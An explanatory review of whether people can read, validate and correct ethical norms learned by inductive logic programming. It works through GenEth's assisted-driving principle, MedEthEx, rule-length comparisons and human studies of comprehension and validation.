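# Can people inspect and correct the ethical rules that machines learn?

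## What is promised when learned norms are called inspectable?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that can choose between actions on ethical grounds. Much of this work uses norms, which are statements of what an agent (a person, a robot or a piece of software) must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Some norms come from law, like speed limits, and some from custom, like queuing. Others are ethical, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives fairness in automated decisions as an example. Logicians sort norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and any one of the three can define the other two. For example, an act is forbidden if the agent is obliged to refrain from it, and permitted if the agent has no such obligation.

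Most norms also have conditions and exceptions. Drivers must keep to the speed limit, but few people would blame one who broke it to get a dying passenger to hospital. Alcaraz describes two ways to read such a case. In the first, the driver still violates the norm, and the world is a little worse than it ideally would be. In the second, the emergency suspends the norm, so the driver doesn't violate it.

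Writing a machine's norms by hand soon becomes difficult, as *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) argues for customer-service chatbots. A company's code of conduct requires honesty but doesn't specify what that means when a customer asks about a slimming product, and no expert can write the rules that connect the code to every such situation. The alternative is to let a program learn norms from situations that people have already judged. Some programs store what they learn in a form nobody can read, while others produce a list of explicit rules, called a learned rule set. Advocates of learned rule sets promise that people can read the rules, find the wrong ones and correct them.

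### How ILP turns judged examples into rules

The usual technique is inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules. The user supplies background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples, and the program searches for a set of rules H that is complete and consistent. H is complete if B and H together imply every positive example e (B ∪ H ⊨ e), and consistent if they imply none of the negative ones (B ∪ H ⊭ e).

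*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates this with four people, of whom Alice is happy and Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The background knowledge records that Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. An ILP program can return the rule that anyone who is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego is happy, which covers Alice and excludes the other three. A top-down search starts with a rule that is too general, such as "everyone is happy", and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers the negative examples. A bottom-up search starts with a description that fits a single example and makes it more general. Either way, the program can build rules only from the vocabulary it has, so no rule will mention salary if nobody recorded salaries.

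Ethical verdicts fit the same scheme. In a chatbot example from Dyoub and colleagues, a trainer enters an answer that sells a product as a healthy way to lose weight, with no evidence for the claim, and marks the answer unethical. From that one example, the program derives a rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer then enters an answer that is backed by evidence and marks it acceptable, so the program narrows the rule to answers that no evidence supports. Two more answers play on the customer's emotions, and the trainer marks only the one that also spreads a false belief as unethical. The program then adds a second rule that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

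Researchers have also used the method in neighbouring fields. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, use ILP to generalise legal rules from past verdicts under the Italian Criminal Code. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, use it to learn the structure of a robot's task from demonstrations because, they argue, people must be able to inspect what an autonomous robot has learned.

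### Why a list of rules looks easier to check than a neural network

A neural network given the same four people would learn a table of numbers that weight the features. The numbers might predict happiness just as well, but nobody could pick one out and object to it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, call this a serious disadvantage of black-box models because it keeps both experts and laypeople from verifying how the system reaches a decision. Alcaraz makes the same complaint about agents that learn by trial and error and receive a penalty for each forbidden act. Designers cannot tell whether such an agent favours some norms over others when they conflict, or whether it might violate one deliberately.

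Norms learned as logical rules are said to be inspectable because logic is close to ordinary language. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) conclude from this closeness, in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, that people can easily read logic programs. A rule also consists of separate conditions, so a critic can dispute one and accept the rest.

### Four claims inside one promise

Advocates promise different things. Cropper and colleagues promise rules that people can read. Dyoub and colleagues describe the output as a set of rules that people can analyse "and adjust if necessary". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) offers practitioners the chance to "inspect, validate, and reason about" an agent's decisions. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), Anderson and Anderson call their learned principles comprehensible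 and auditable. These are at least four different claims, and a learned rule set could be readable without meeting any of the others.

The weakest promise is that a person can read the rules and put each one into their own words. A stronger promise is that the reader can predict which verdict the rules imply in a situation nobody has discussed. Prediction is harder than reading because several rules may apply at once, and because a rule's wording may hide details that affect the verdict. "Near a danger zone" is plain English, but the verdict depends on code somebody wrote to decide what counts as near. ILP researchers have a demanding standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which requires that people perform measurably better themselves after receiving the learned rules.

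The third claim is that a person will notice a wrong rule. This requires validation, which means comparing what the rules imply with what people want. Checking whether a system follows its rules is a separate task, since a system can follow a bad rule perfectly. Someone who can predict the verdict in any situation they are given might still never think of the one where the verdict is appalling. The last claim is that people can correct the wrong rule with lasting effect. The edit has to do what its author intended without spoiling other verdicts, and it has to survive relearning, when the learner runs again after cases, features or rules have changed.

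*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from safety rules that experts wrote for agents built on language models, and uses ILP to revise them as users mark the agents' behaviour safe or unsafe. One such rule blocks a destructive file operation unless the target is a temporary file. On a scale of 1 to 5, ten practitioners rated the revised rules and a language-model classifier that had learned from the same markings. The rules averaged higher than the classifier for interpretability (4.97 against 3.45), ease of modification (4.83 against 2.73) and trust (4.80 against 2.77).

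The scores are good evidence for the first claim and show that practitioners expect the fourth to hold, although only ten people took part and the rules were partly learned safety rules rather than ethical norms. The scores provide little evidence about the third, because every participant saw the correct label next to the explanation and so nobody had to find a mistake unaided. Participants proposed precise edits, but Ma and colleagues report how easy people judged the editing to be, not whether the edits worked. Few researchers have watched people check learned norms, while more have studied people working with hand-written norms, robot specifications and medical rule bases.

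### GenEth: duties, cases and difference tuples

A small principle for assisted driving, learned by the program GenEth, provides a concrete example for examining the four claims. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth to work out ethical principles in dialogue with ethicists (*GenEth*, 2014). Their approach rests on the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another duty overrides it. According to the Andersons, Ross's defenders held that people see intuitively which duty should take priority in a particular case, but gave no general principle for deciding. GenEth infers one from verdicts on which ethicists agree. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think machines should not be making decisions.

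GenEth stores each ethically relevant feature of an action as an integer that gives the degree to which the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature has one duty, either to maximise it (respect for autonomy, say) or to minimise it (harm). GenEth then represents the action as a list of integers, one per duty, positive where the action satisfies the duty and negative where it violates it.

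A case consists of two possible actions and a verdict on which is ethically preferable. GenEth turns each case into a difference tuple, a list of numbers showing how much better or worse one action does than the other on each duty. Subtracting the less preferable action's values from the more preferable action's gives a positive case, and reversing the subtraction gives a negative one. The ethicist never has to supply negative examples separately, because judging one action preferable to another also means judging that the second is not preferable to the first.

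In the driving example, the driver is speeding, straying from the lane or about to hit something, and the question is whether the car's automated control should take over. There are five duties, all to be maximised: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. They appear below as collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, in that order. A higher number is always better, so +2 on harm means much better prevention of harm.

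In Case 1, there is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0), and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Both actions avoid the collision and leave the lane, so they differ only on autonomy. The verdict is that the car should not take control, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2, 0, 0).

A principle, in GenEth, is the whole learned rule for deciding which of two actions is preferable. It becomes a norm once a system has to act on it, by picking the most preferable action available. Its form is a series of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a disjunct, and any one disjunct is enough to make the principle true. Inside a disjunct stand lower bounds joined by "and". With Δd for the difference between the two actions on duty d, a disjunct looks like this:

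Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ

The principle is true of a pair of actions when the first is preferable to the second. The Andersons did not give each duty a weight and add up the scores, because they had proved in earlier work that linear weights cannot capture how duties interact. They also considered support vector machines, but judged that the resulting models explain almost nothing. A decision tree built from the same driving cases gave a rule that was less clear and covered fewer new cases.

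### Learning from Cases 1 and 2

GenEth searches top-down, starting with a principle that is always true because every lower bound is set to the smallest value a difference can take. It then raises the bounds until the principle covers no negative cases. If the principle no longer covers some positive cases, the program adds a new disjunct, also starting from the lowest bounds, and raises its bounds until it excludes all the negative cases but still covers at least one of the remaining positive cases. It repeats this step until the principle covers every positive case.

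When the ethicist enters Case 1, the system has only three features: collision, lane and autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2, and the starting principle sets the lower bound for each difference at −2, written (−2, −2, −2). This principle covers the positive case (0, 0, 2) but also wrongly covers the negative case (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound by one step, to −1, excludes the negative case and gives the principle (−2, −2, −1). The first two bounds exclude nothing, so the principle requires only that the autonomy difference be at least −1.

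In Case 2 the driver has been weaving in and out of the lane with nothing visible ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) on the three duties, and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The verdict this time is to take control, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2).

GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2), now with two cases of each sign. To exclude the negative version of Case 1 it needs autonomy ≥ −1, and to exclude the negative version of Case 2 it needs lane ≥ −1. The disjunct (−2, −1, −1) does both. It still covers the positive version of Case 1, but it has lost that of Case 2, where autonomy stands at −2. So the program opens a second disjunct and raises its bound on lane. At 0 the disjunct would still let in the negative version of Case 1, whose difference on lane is exactly 0. At 1 it lets in neither negative case and covers the positive case that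 was missing. The principle after two cases is:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

The vocabulary grows in the same dialogue. Case 3 adds speed and harm as features, but the principle doesn't change because it already gives the right answer. Case 4 requires wider ranges for collision and harm, from −2 to 2, and the program adds a disjunct and an extra bound on harm. Contradictions between verdicts also expand the vocabulary. GenEth detects when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must have left out either a feature that only one of the cases has or a finer difference of degree.

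### The six cases and the five disjuncts

Anderson and Anderson give six driving cases in all.

| Case | Situation | Preferable action | Positive case (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing visible ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
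| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the GPS destination is a hospital | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver, alone in the car, starts to brake for a bale of hay, cannot change lanes, and has a vehicle close behind that would hit the car if it braked suddenly | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit with no visible excuse | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
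| 6 | A person is in front of the car, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake, and time is running out | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

From these six cases and their negatives GenEth learned a principle with five disjuncts. One action is preferable to another if, compared with the other, its differences satisfy any of the following:

1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
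4. speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Case 2 satisfies disjunct 1, Case 4 disjunct 2, Cases 3 and 6 disjunct 3, Case 5 disjunct 4, and Case 1 disjunct 5. These numbers follow the paper's text. The paper's graph swaps the numbers of disjuncts 4 and 5, so it connects Case 1 to "disjunct 4" and Case 5 to "disjunct 5".

A patient reader with the table can find the reason for each bound. Disjunct 4 has a harm condition because of Case 3, the hospital trip, which becomes (0, 0, −2, 2, −2) when reversed. Without that condition, the disjunct would favor stopping the driver, since taking control does better on speed. Each of the four bounds in disjunct 5 comes from a different reversed case: lane from Case 2, autonomy from Case 1, speed from Case 5 and harm from Case 6. The harm bound was −3 after four cases, and it rose to −1 because Case 6, with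 a person in front of the car, gives a harm difference of −2 when reversed.

The Andersons also put the principle into everyday words: staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

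### What the ethicist can see and change

GenEth shows an ethicist three things on one screen. A dialog box shows the case just entered, with its preferable action, features and duties, for the ethicist to confirm. A tabbed window below it shows the current principle in natural language, with one disjunct per tab. A continually updated graph below the tabs links each case to its features, each feature to its duty, and each case to the disjunct it satisfies.

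The links matter for the promise because they let a person trace a system's decision back to the disjunct responsible for it, the cases that led to that disjunct, and the sources of those cases. Anderson and Anderson see this as a way to justify the action by analogy with agreed cases, and a critic could use the same links equally well to challenge it.

The ethicist can create new types of dilemma, save them and reopen them later. The ethicist can also add, edit or delete cases, and can add, rename or delete features even without a new case. A help system suggests what type of case might refine the principle further. The ethicist can display every detail of the principle, but Anderson and Anderson list no command for rewriting a disjunct. Someone who objects to disjunct 1 has to change the cases or features behind it, and GenEth then rebuilds all the disjuncts, starting from the principle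 that is always true.

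## How long do learned rule sets become?

GenEth's principle for driving is a dozen lines long, and a patient reader can trace every bound in it to one of six cases. Whether people could do the same with larger rule sets depends on how long those sets get and how length is measured.

### Ways to measure length

The simplest measure of a rule set's length is the number of rules, but one rule may contain a single condition and another a dozen. ILP researchers therefore often count literals, the individual conditions and conclusions that make up the rules. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) define program size this way in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*. The number of conditions is a better guide to the reader's work than the number of rules, because a reader has to understand every condition and might dispute any of them.

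Some conditions in a learned rule need hardly any thought. Dovier and colleagues print one rule that XAI-LAW learned from past verdicts, which concludes that R has done damage to V if four conditions hold: R and V are different, R is an agent, V is an agent, and R slapped V. People could disagree only about whether R slapped V.

Exceptions take more effort to read than other conditions. In a rule that Dovier and colleagues wrote by hand, stealing something by snatching it is snatch theft unless the snatching involved violence against the person. The exception adds only one condition to the count, but the reader has to establish that there was no violence and also find the rule that applies if there was, because violence turns the offence into robbery.

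Nesting is the number of definitions between a rule and the facts of a case. In another hand-written part of XAI-LAW, one person has injured another if they intended harm and caused the other person an illness. A second rule defines causing an illness, and a third counts every physical illness as an illness. Each rule is short, but a reader needs all three to know whether a skin lesion is enough for a conviction. GenEth's principles have no nesting, because each bound applies directly to a difference between scores.

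### The sizes of actual rule sets

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a forerunner of GenEth that advises health workers. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi) uses ILP to judge the conduct of customer-service staff. The table compares the rules learned in these two papers with GenEth's and XAI-LAW's, and with two lists from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. Those two lists describe how trained agents behave, not how anyone should behave, so they are evidence only about length.

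| Rule set | What the program learned from | Rules | Conditions as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx, refusal of treatment | 4 cases | 4 | 12 |
| GenEth, assisted driving | 6 cases | 5 | 9 |
| Customer-service ethics | 3 scenarios | 3 | 10 |
| XAI-LAW, Italian criminal law | about 22 judgments for most groups of articles, 70 for the largest | no count given | 4 in the one printed rule |
| Warehouse agent | recorded behaviour | 10 | 38 |
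| Adversary in a simulated contest over a location | recorded behaviour | 5 | 16 |

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult patient has rejected a treatment, and the health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. Three duties matter: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. Harm and benefit each have three levels, and the patient's decision either is or isn't fully autonomous, which makes 18 possible cases. From verdicts on four of them, MedEthEx learned four clauses, which work like GenEth's disjuncts. One action is preferable to the other if the differences between them satisfy any of these:

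1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
3. harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
4. benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

The printed version has four more bounds, all at −4, the lowest possible difference, where they exclude nothing.

Each clause comes from one training case. Clause 1 comes from the case of a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and whose decision the worker should accept. It also covers the eight other cases in which the decision is fully autonomous. Clause 4 comes from the case of a patient whose depression leads him to refuse safe surgery for a large growth on his face, which is the only case the other three clauses don't cover. The program learned four clauses from four training cases, so in that sense it compressed nothing. But the four clauses cover all 18 cases, and the list will grow only if an ethicist rejects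 one of the verdicts.

Anderson and colleagues also state the result in one sentence: the worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate, to any degree, the duty to prevent harm, or severely violate the duty to benefit the patient. This is much easier to understand than the bounds. To read "autonomy ≥ −2" as "not fully autonomous", a reader must know that challenging a fully autonomous decision gives a difference of −3.

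GenEth's driving principle barely compresses its cases either. It has five disjuncts for six cases, and only Cases 3 and 6 share one. The principle also applies to far more situations than MedEthEx does. The ranges of its five duties allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 difference tuples. Many of these would never arise on a road, but the rest are still too many to check one by one, whereas a reader can check 18 cases that way.

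The customer-service program learned one rule from each scenario. The first makes it unethical to attract customers with a sensitive but irrelevant slogan, such as "environmentally friendly". The others concern disparaging a competitor and breaching confidentiality. Half of the rules' ten conditions only state what kind of thing a variable stands for. Even this short list contains a mistake. The confidentiality rule should forbid telling client 1 about client 2 without authorisation, but as printed it forbids telling client 2 about client 2 whenever client 1 isn't authorised to hear it.

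Dovier and colleagues don't report how many rules XAI-LAW learned. Their figures of between 11 and 93,996 for different groups of articles are counts of the candidate rules the program could choose from. The learned rules join the hand-written ones, with a marker that shows users when a verdict rests on an earlier judgment. A reader therefore has to consider both kinds of rule together.

All these learned rule sets are short, but each covers only one dilemma, a few scenarios or a small simulated world. The sets that people write by hand for whole robots are longer, with 15 to 39 SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms of the form "when trigger then response, unless exception"). Some medical rule bases contain thousands of rules.

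### What makes a rule set grow

GenEth's principles grow as the ethicist enters cases. The driving principle had one condition after Case 1, three after Case 2, five after Case 4 and nine after Case 6. Disjuncts also get longer. The one GenEth learned from Case 1 started as a single bound on autonomy and now has four bounds.

Exceptions have a similar effect on hand-written rules. When a known criminal case shows that one of XAI-LAW's rules is too strict, Dovier and colleagues add a condition of the form "not exception" to the rule. The reader then also has to find out what counts as an exception.

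Any rule may need a condition for each new feature, and wider value ranges allow finer distinctions. After Case 4, for example, GenEth set a bound of harm ≥ −3, which would have excluded nothing when differences ran only from −2 to 2.

Noisy verdicts can also lengthen a rule set. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot for teenagers' mental health. In response to the same message from a user who is sad and wants to die, some trainers advise restraining the user, while others maliciously advise encouragement. A program that tries to fit every verdict learns one rule for each piece of advice.

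To resolve a contradiction, GenEth would have the ethicist expand the vocabulary, while the program that Wang and colleagues built discards one of the conflicting rules. It scores each rule by the number of examples that support it minus the number that conflict with it, and keeps the rule with the higher score. In their test, the only remaining rule was to restrain a user who wants to die. This method keeps the list short and removed bad advice in this test, but it would also remove a sound distinction that only a minority of trainers had noticed.

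### Why checking takes longer than reading

Rules that look reasonable separately can combine badly, so approving each rule is not enough to approve the set. "Stay in lane" and "avoid collisions" both look reasonable, for example. But suppose a driver who is staying in lane is about to hit a traffic cone, and the car's automated control could swerve into an empty lane. Taking control does better on avoiding collisions, so disjunct 2 of the driving principle makes it preferable. Leaving the driver in charge does better on staying in lane, so disjunct 1 makes that preferable. GenEth treats two actions as equally good when each is preferable to the other, so under this principle swerving is no better than hitting the cone.

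A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. GenEth's five disjuncts therefore have 10 pairs, while a set of 39 rules has 741 pairs and 9,139 triples, and a set of 1,036 rules has 536,130 pairs. At one minute per pair, a reader would need 10 minutes to check GenEth's pairs, more than 12 hours to check the 741, and more than four years of full-time work to check the 536,130.

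These counts overstate the work when some rules can't apply together or lead to the same action. The ten warehouse rules make 45 pairs, but every rule specifies whether the agent is carrying nothing, a shelf due for delivery, or some other shelf. Only ten pairs have the same load and different actions. In one of those pairs, both rules are for an agent carrying nothing. Under the first, it should go forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Under the second, it should turn left if one such shelf is within two cells to the south and another is within three to the north. Both rules apply if one of these shelves is a cell to the north and another is two cells to the south. A reader can dismiss the other 35 pairs quickly, but only because the rules all describe the load in the same way.

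### When a short rule is too short

A short rule is easier to read, but it may be short because it lacks a condition it needs. Wang and colleagues give the example of Alice, a user who is sad and wants to die, and whom the chatbot should restrain. The learning program selects the smallest rule that fits, so it drops one of the two conditions and produces the rule that the chatbot should restrain anyone who is sad. This rule is clear and agrees with every verdict the program has received so far. The program restores the condition "wants to die" only after it receives the case of Bob, who is sad because he has lost his job, and whom the chatbot should encourage.

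Disjunct 1 of the driving principle has the same fault. It requires only lane ≥ 1 and sets no bound on harm, so staying in lane counts as preferable even when swerving would save a pedestrian. None of the six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm or avoiding a collision, so GenEth never had to add the bound. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the risk in MedEthEx, calling the reach of clause 2 "somewhat speculative". The program treats a clause as correct for untested cases until it is given a contrary verdict.

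The program that produced the warehouse rules searches for the list with the fewest conditions and conclusions, to make it easier to interpret. These lists matched almost 30% of the warehouse agents' actions by the end of training, so someone who understood all ten rules would still know little about most of what the agent does. This may be due more to the difficulty of capturing movement in rules than to the lists' brevity, because an agent can reach the same position in several ways, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once.

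Sharma and colleagues show that a preference for short rule sets can lead a learner to call everything true. One common way to score a rule set adds its number of literals to the number of training examples it gets wrong, and the learner picks the lowest score. If all the examples are positive, a rule set that calls everything true wins because it is as short as possible and makes no errors. GenEth avoids this problem because every case also supplies a negative example. Even with both kinds of example, though, this scoring can exclude important exceptions. An exception that adds two literals and corrects one verdict raises the score by one, so the learner leaves it out, however serious the case.

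Their alternative penalizes a rule for covering too much. It measures how many bits someone would need to pick out the observed examples from everything the rule covers. In their illustration, the possible examples are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the three observed ones are all prime. A rule about primes covers four numbers. There are four ways to pick three of them, so identifying the observed ones takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a rule covered all ten numbers, there would be 120 ways to pick three, and identifying the observed ones would take log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits.

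Sharma and colleagues compared an approximate version of this measure with the simpler measure on games and puzzles, not ethical cases. The approximate version was 9.2 percentage points more accurate on average when the program was given only positive examples, and 25.9 points more accurate when it was given only negative ones. They found no significant difference on the standard mixtures of both. The examples that could have proved a very short norm too general are therefore as important for an inspector to see as the norm itself.

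## Can people tell from reading formal rules that they are wrong?

Even a rule as short as disjunct 1 of the driving principle can be wrong, so the promise that people can correct learned rules depends on whether readers notice the errors. ILP researchers have tested whether people can use the rules that a program learned, and robotics researchers have tested whether people can tell when a robot's rules would let it fail. The rules in these studies were about family trees, games, sorting, electrical circuits and robots on a grid, not ethical norms, so the results are only indirect evidence about norms.

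### Learning from a program's rules

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed the standard of ultra-strong learning in 1988, along with two easier ones. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in symbolic form, as ILP programs do. People who receive an ultra-strong learner's rules must outperform people who have studied only the training examples.

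Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, reported the first system to meet the highest of these standards. They based their measure of understanding on the reading comprehension tests that schoolchildren take. A group of people briefly study a set of rules, then use them to classify new, randomly drawn examples without seeing the rules again. They define the rules' comprehensibility for that group as the group's mean accuracy.

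In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students with some training in logic and the programming language Prolog read four sets of rules about family trees. Each set defined one relation (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor) under the name "p". For each set, students answered seven questions, such as whether p held between two people, and said what p meant. Those who worked out the meaning scored higher. The ancestor rules were the hardest because they refer back to themselves, and only 32 students named that relation correctly. Those 32 averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for students who gave a wrong name.

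The second experiment disguised the grandparent rules as a problem in an invented chemistry. Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote down an attempt, and one got it right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions. After reading the four rules that an ILP program called Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.24. Practice doesn't explain most of the gain, because a separate group of 21 who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33.

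This is good evidence that people can learn from a rule set to predict its verdicts. But the students were a favourable sample, since they all had a good background in logic. They also had only four rules to master, with two conditions each, and even the more successful group got a quarter of the answers wrong.

The way rules are organised also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, who compared decision sets, in which each rule stands alone, with decision lists, in which a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does. People answered questions about the decision sets faster and more accurately. This suggests that GenEth's disjuncts, which each stand alone, are easier to understand than a decision list would be.

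### When a correct explanation makes people worse

Learned rules can also lower people's performance. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. An ILP program had learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two moves was to create two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. Its rule for winning in three was to create one threat, let the opponent block it, and then apply the two-move rule.

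The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low. All 58 practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. After training, the group with explanations did better than the other group at winning in two moves (p = 0.028) and about as well at winning in one. Its scores at winning in three moves fell after the explanations (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct.

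Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on a helpful explanation. One limit is on size. They picture a learner as searching through all the rule sets that could be built from the available parts, and estimate the number of possible sets as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates a rule can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. The Island Game has four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per rule. This gives about a thousand possible sets of two rules, a million of four rules, and 34 billion of seven rules, which is the length of the strategy for winning in three moves. Judging by how people described their own strategies, the researchers estimate that the online participants could manage about two rules and a group of university students about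 four.

The other limit is on effort, measured by the number of symbols a person has to keep in mind while working through the rule. An explanation helps only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move is to make a move that wins, so it saves the player no effort.

If people can take in only two to four rules, GenEth's five disjuncts would be too many. But the estimate comes from one game and a few written answers, and the student group of only 13 showed no significant effect. Someone inspecting norms also has an advantage over these players, because they can keep the list in front of them.

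### Teaching order and explanations written by language models

Two later experiments found less benefit from explanations. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues asked people to arrange fruit by weight using a balance scale. One task was to merge two rows already in order, and the other was to sort a jumbled row. The researchers analysed results from 79 people in four groups, which differed in which task they learned first and whether they saw explanations of merging drawn from machine-learned rules. People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task.

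In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the list of possible faults. An ILP program learned this strategy, and language models explained it in English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had no explanation, 62 had one written by the language models, and 42 had a short one written by experts. Overall, neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's choices on circuits or on two related puzzles. Among the 56 people who had done well on the first question, only the experts' explanations helped with circuits. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it's weaker evidence.

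Language models had also judged the explanations, and preferred the model-written ones to templates that experts had made for earlier experiments. When the researchers checked by hand, they found a critical error in some of the explanations that had been rated highly. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations. Even so, there is reason for caution about the high interpretability scores that ten practitioners gave AutoSpec's rules, because people may do no better after reading an explanation that seems very clear to them.

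### Applying a rule and validating it

All these experiments counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the learned rule. Someone who applied disjunct 1 of the driving principle perfectly would therefore get full marks for ranking staying in lane above swerving to save a pedestrian.

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, draw a similar distinction between explainable and explained models. They call a model explainable if an expert understands it and knows how to apply it to new cases, and explained only once the expert also accepts it, based on its accuracy and on knowledge from outside the data. For example, a doctor might understand a rule about three measurements but see no reason why it should be true.

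The two tasks also differ in their logic. Applying a rule R to a case x means finding out whether R(x) holds. Validating R means establishing that everything it allows is acceptable:

for every x, if R(x) then x is acceptable

A single case that R allows but nobody should accept refutes this claim. To prove it, the reader has to either find an argument that covers every case R allows or check the cases one at a time.

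Disjunct 1 has one condition, which is true of 7,290 of the 18,225 possible difference tuples. In 3,240 of those, the action it favours does worse at preventing harm. A reader doesn't know in advance which of these tuples could occur on a road. The reader will probably think first of the weaving driver from whom GenEth learned the condition, and the disjunct gives the right verdict in that case.

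Recognising what a rule is for may even make its faults harder to see. Without a separate definition of "parent", the great-grandparent relation takes eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. Students who realised what the eight rules were for could answer from their own knowledge of families. If one of the rules had been missing, they might have kept giving sensible answers without noticing, though Muggleton and colleagues didn't test this. The customer-service rule that confuses client 1 with client 2 may have got into print for a similar reason, since anyone who knows that the rule is about confidentiality can easily read the intended meaning into it.

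### Capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested validation directly in *STL*. Their rules were robot specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what must be true and when. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z is below 1.69 at every moment from 470 to 491, and F[473,491](y < 10.54) means that y is below 10.54 at at least one moment from 473 to 491. Both expressions come from a formula that a program learned from data.

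The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. They saw a grid on which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. They also saw a specification for the blue team's plans. A specification counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it would lose.

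To see how a specification can fail, suppose it requires blue to avoid red at all times, reach the flag within the first 20 steps, and be at home at some point in the first 30. The obvious plan, fetching the flag and bringing it home, wins the game. But if blue starts at home, it meets the last requirement before it moves. It can then satisfy the specification by walking to the flag and staying there, which doesn't win the game.

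Participants practised with feedback, and then each judged 30 specifications for $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer. They averaged 13.6 correct answers, or 45%. Choosing at random among the three possible answers would have averaged 33%, but always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

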